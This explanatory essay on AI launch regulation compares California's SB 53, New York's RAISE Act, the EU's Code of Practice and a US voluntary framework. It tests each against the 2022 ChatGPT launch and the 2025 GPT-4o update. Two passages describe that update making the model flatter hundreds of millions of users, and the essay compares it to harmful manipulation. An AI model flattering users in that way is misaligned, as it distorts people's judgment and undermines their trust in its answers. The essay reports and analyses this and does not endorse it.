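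SB 53 holds companies to what they publish, so its force depends on how precisely they write. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating the law with its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as high-risk for cybersecurity, and the group argued that the company's own framework therefore required safeguards against the model's misbehavior that OpenAI hadn't put in place. OpenAI answered that the wording was ambiguous, that the safeguards were meant for models that could also act on their own for long periods, and that it had complied. Both readings may be defensible, which is a weakness of letting companies write the text they are held to.

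SB 53 would not have covered ChatGPT in 2022. Outside estimates put the training of GPT-3.5 at a few times 10²⁴ operations, well below the law's threshold, and OpenAI's revenue was small. Even the release of a larger model might not have counted as deployment, because the law's definition excludes giving people access mainly to develop or evaluate a model, and a company could argue that a "research preview" does that. The argument would be weak for a product open to anyone, but the people who launched ChatGPT did say its purpose was learning.

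The April 2025 update probably falls outside the law too. OpenAI has never published the size of GPT-4o, but estimates put it below the California threshold. If it were above, someone would have to decide whether a change of personality was a substantial modification. The report would then cover catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. Flattery of hundreds of millions of users doesn't fit that definition, so OpenAI could have published a complete report without mentioning the designers who thought the model felt off.

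New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have required large developers to record their safety tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and to keep those records for as long as a model was in use and five years after that. It would also have prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 only after the legislature agreed to replace most of this with language close to California's. Companies had objected to facing different rules in each state, which is a fair complaint, but New York gave up the record-keeping requirement, which would have been the most useful clause for anyone reconstructing a launch later. The amended law does require developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California,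 and it creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers.

### Europe's code and Washington's voluntary framework

The European Union comes closest to requiring a record of the decision itself. Its AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2, 2025, and a voluntary Code of Practice published that July describes one way to comply. The Act binds everyone who offers such models in the EU, whether or not they sign the code. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

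That chapter concerns models with "systemic risk," which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Before putting one on the market, a signatory must send the EU's AI Office a report explaining why the risks are acceptable, under what conditions that justification would no longer hold, and how the company decided to proceed, including whether outsiders had any input. Companies must keep the documentation for at least ten years.

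Such a report on Bard would have had to explain what Google did with its reviewers' advice, or mislead a regulator by leaving that out. The public would still see little, because signatories need to publish only a summary, and only where that helps to reduce the risks. A company could also describe its decision in a few bland sentences, but the AI Office can ask for more, and the Act gave it the power to impose fines from August 2026.

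GPT-3.5 would also have fallen below the European threshold. OpenAI would still have had to give the AI Office basic technical documentation on request, and calling ChatGPT a free preview would not have exempted it, since the Act covers products supplied free of charge. GPT-4o was probably above the threshold, but the Act gives developers until August 2027 to bring models already on the market into compliance. If the duties had applied in April 2025, OpenAI would have had to consider whether the update undermined its earlier justification. The code lists "harmful manipulation" as a risk, meaning the strategic distortion of people's beliefs or behavior on a large scale. A chatbot that praises everyone's ideas is closer to that than to anything in California's law, although nobody at OpenAI was trying to change what users believed.

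| Rule | What the developer must produce | Who sees it | ChatGPT, 2022 | GPT-4o update, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Safety framework and a report by release day | The public | Not covered | Probably not covered |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same, from 2027 | The public and a state office | Not covered | Probably not covered |
| EU code, safety chapter | Risk report that includes how the company decided | The AI Office | Not covered | Possibly covered, after the transition period |
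| US voluntary framework | Early access to the model | The federal government | Unclear | Unclear |

The American framework is the least documented of the four. A June 2026 executive order called for voluntary arrangements that give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but that same month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until July 1. Lawfare concluded that the result works like a license. Officials may now know more about why a release did or didn't go ahead, but The Information reported that in early November the administration was still refusing to disclose information about the framework.

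Whether such a rule would have applied to ChatGPT depends on how officials define a leading model, since OpenAI already had a stronger model, GPT-4. The full 30 days would have been about twice as long as OpenAI took to launch ChatGPT after deciding to do so.
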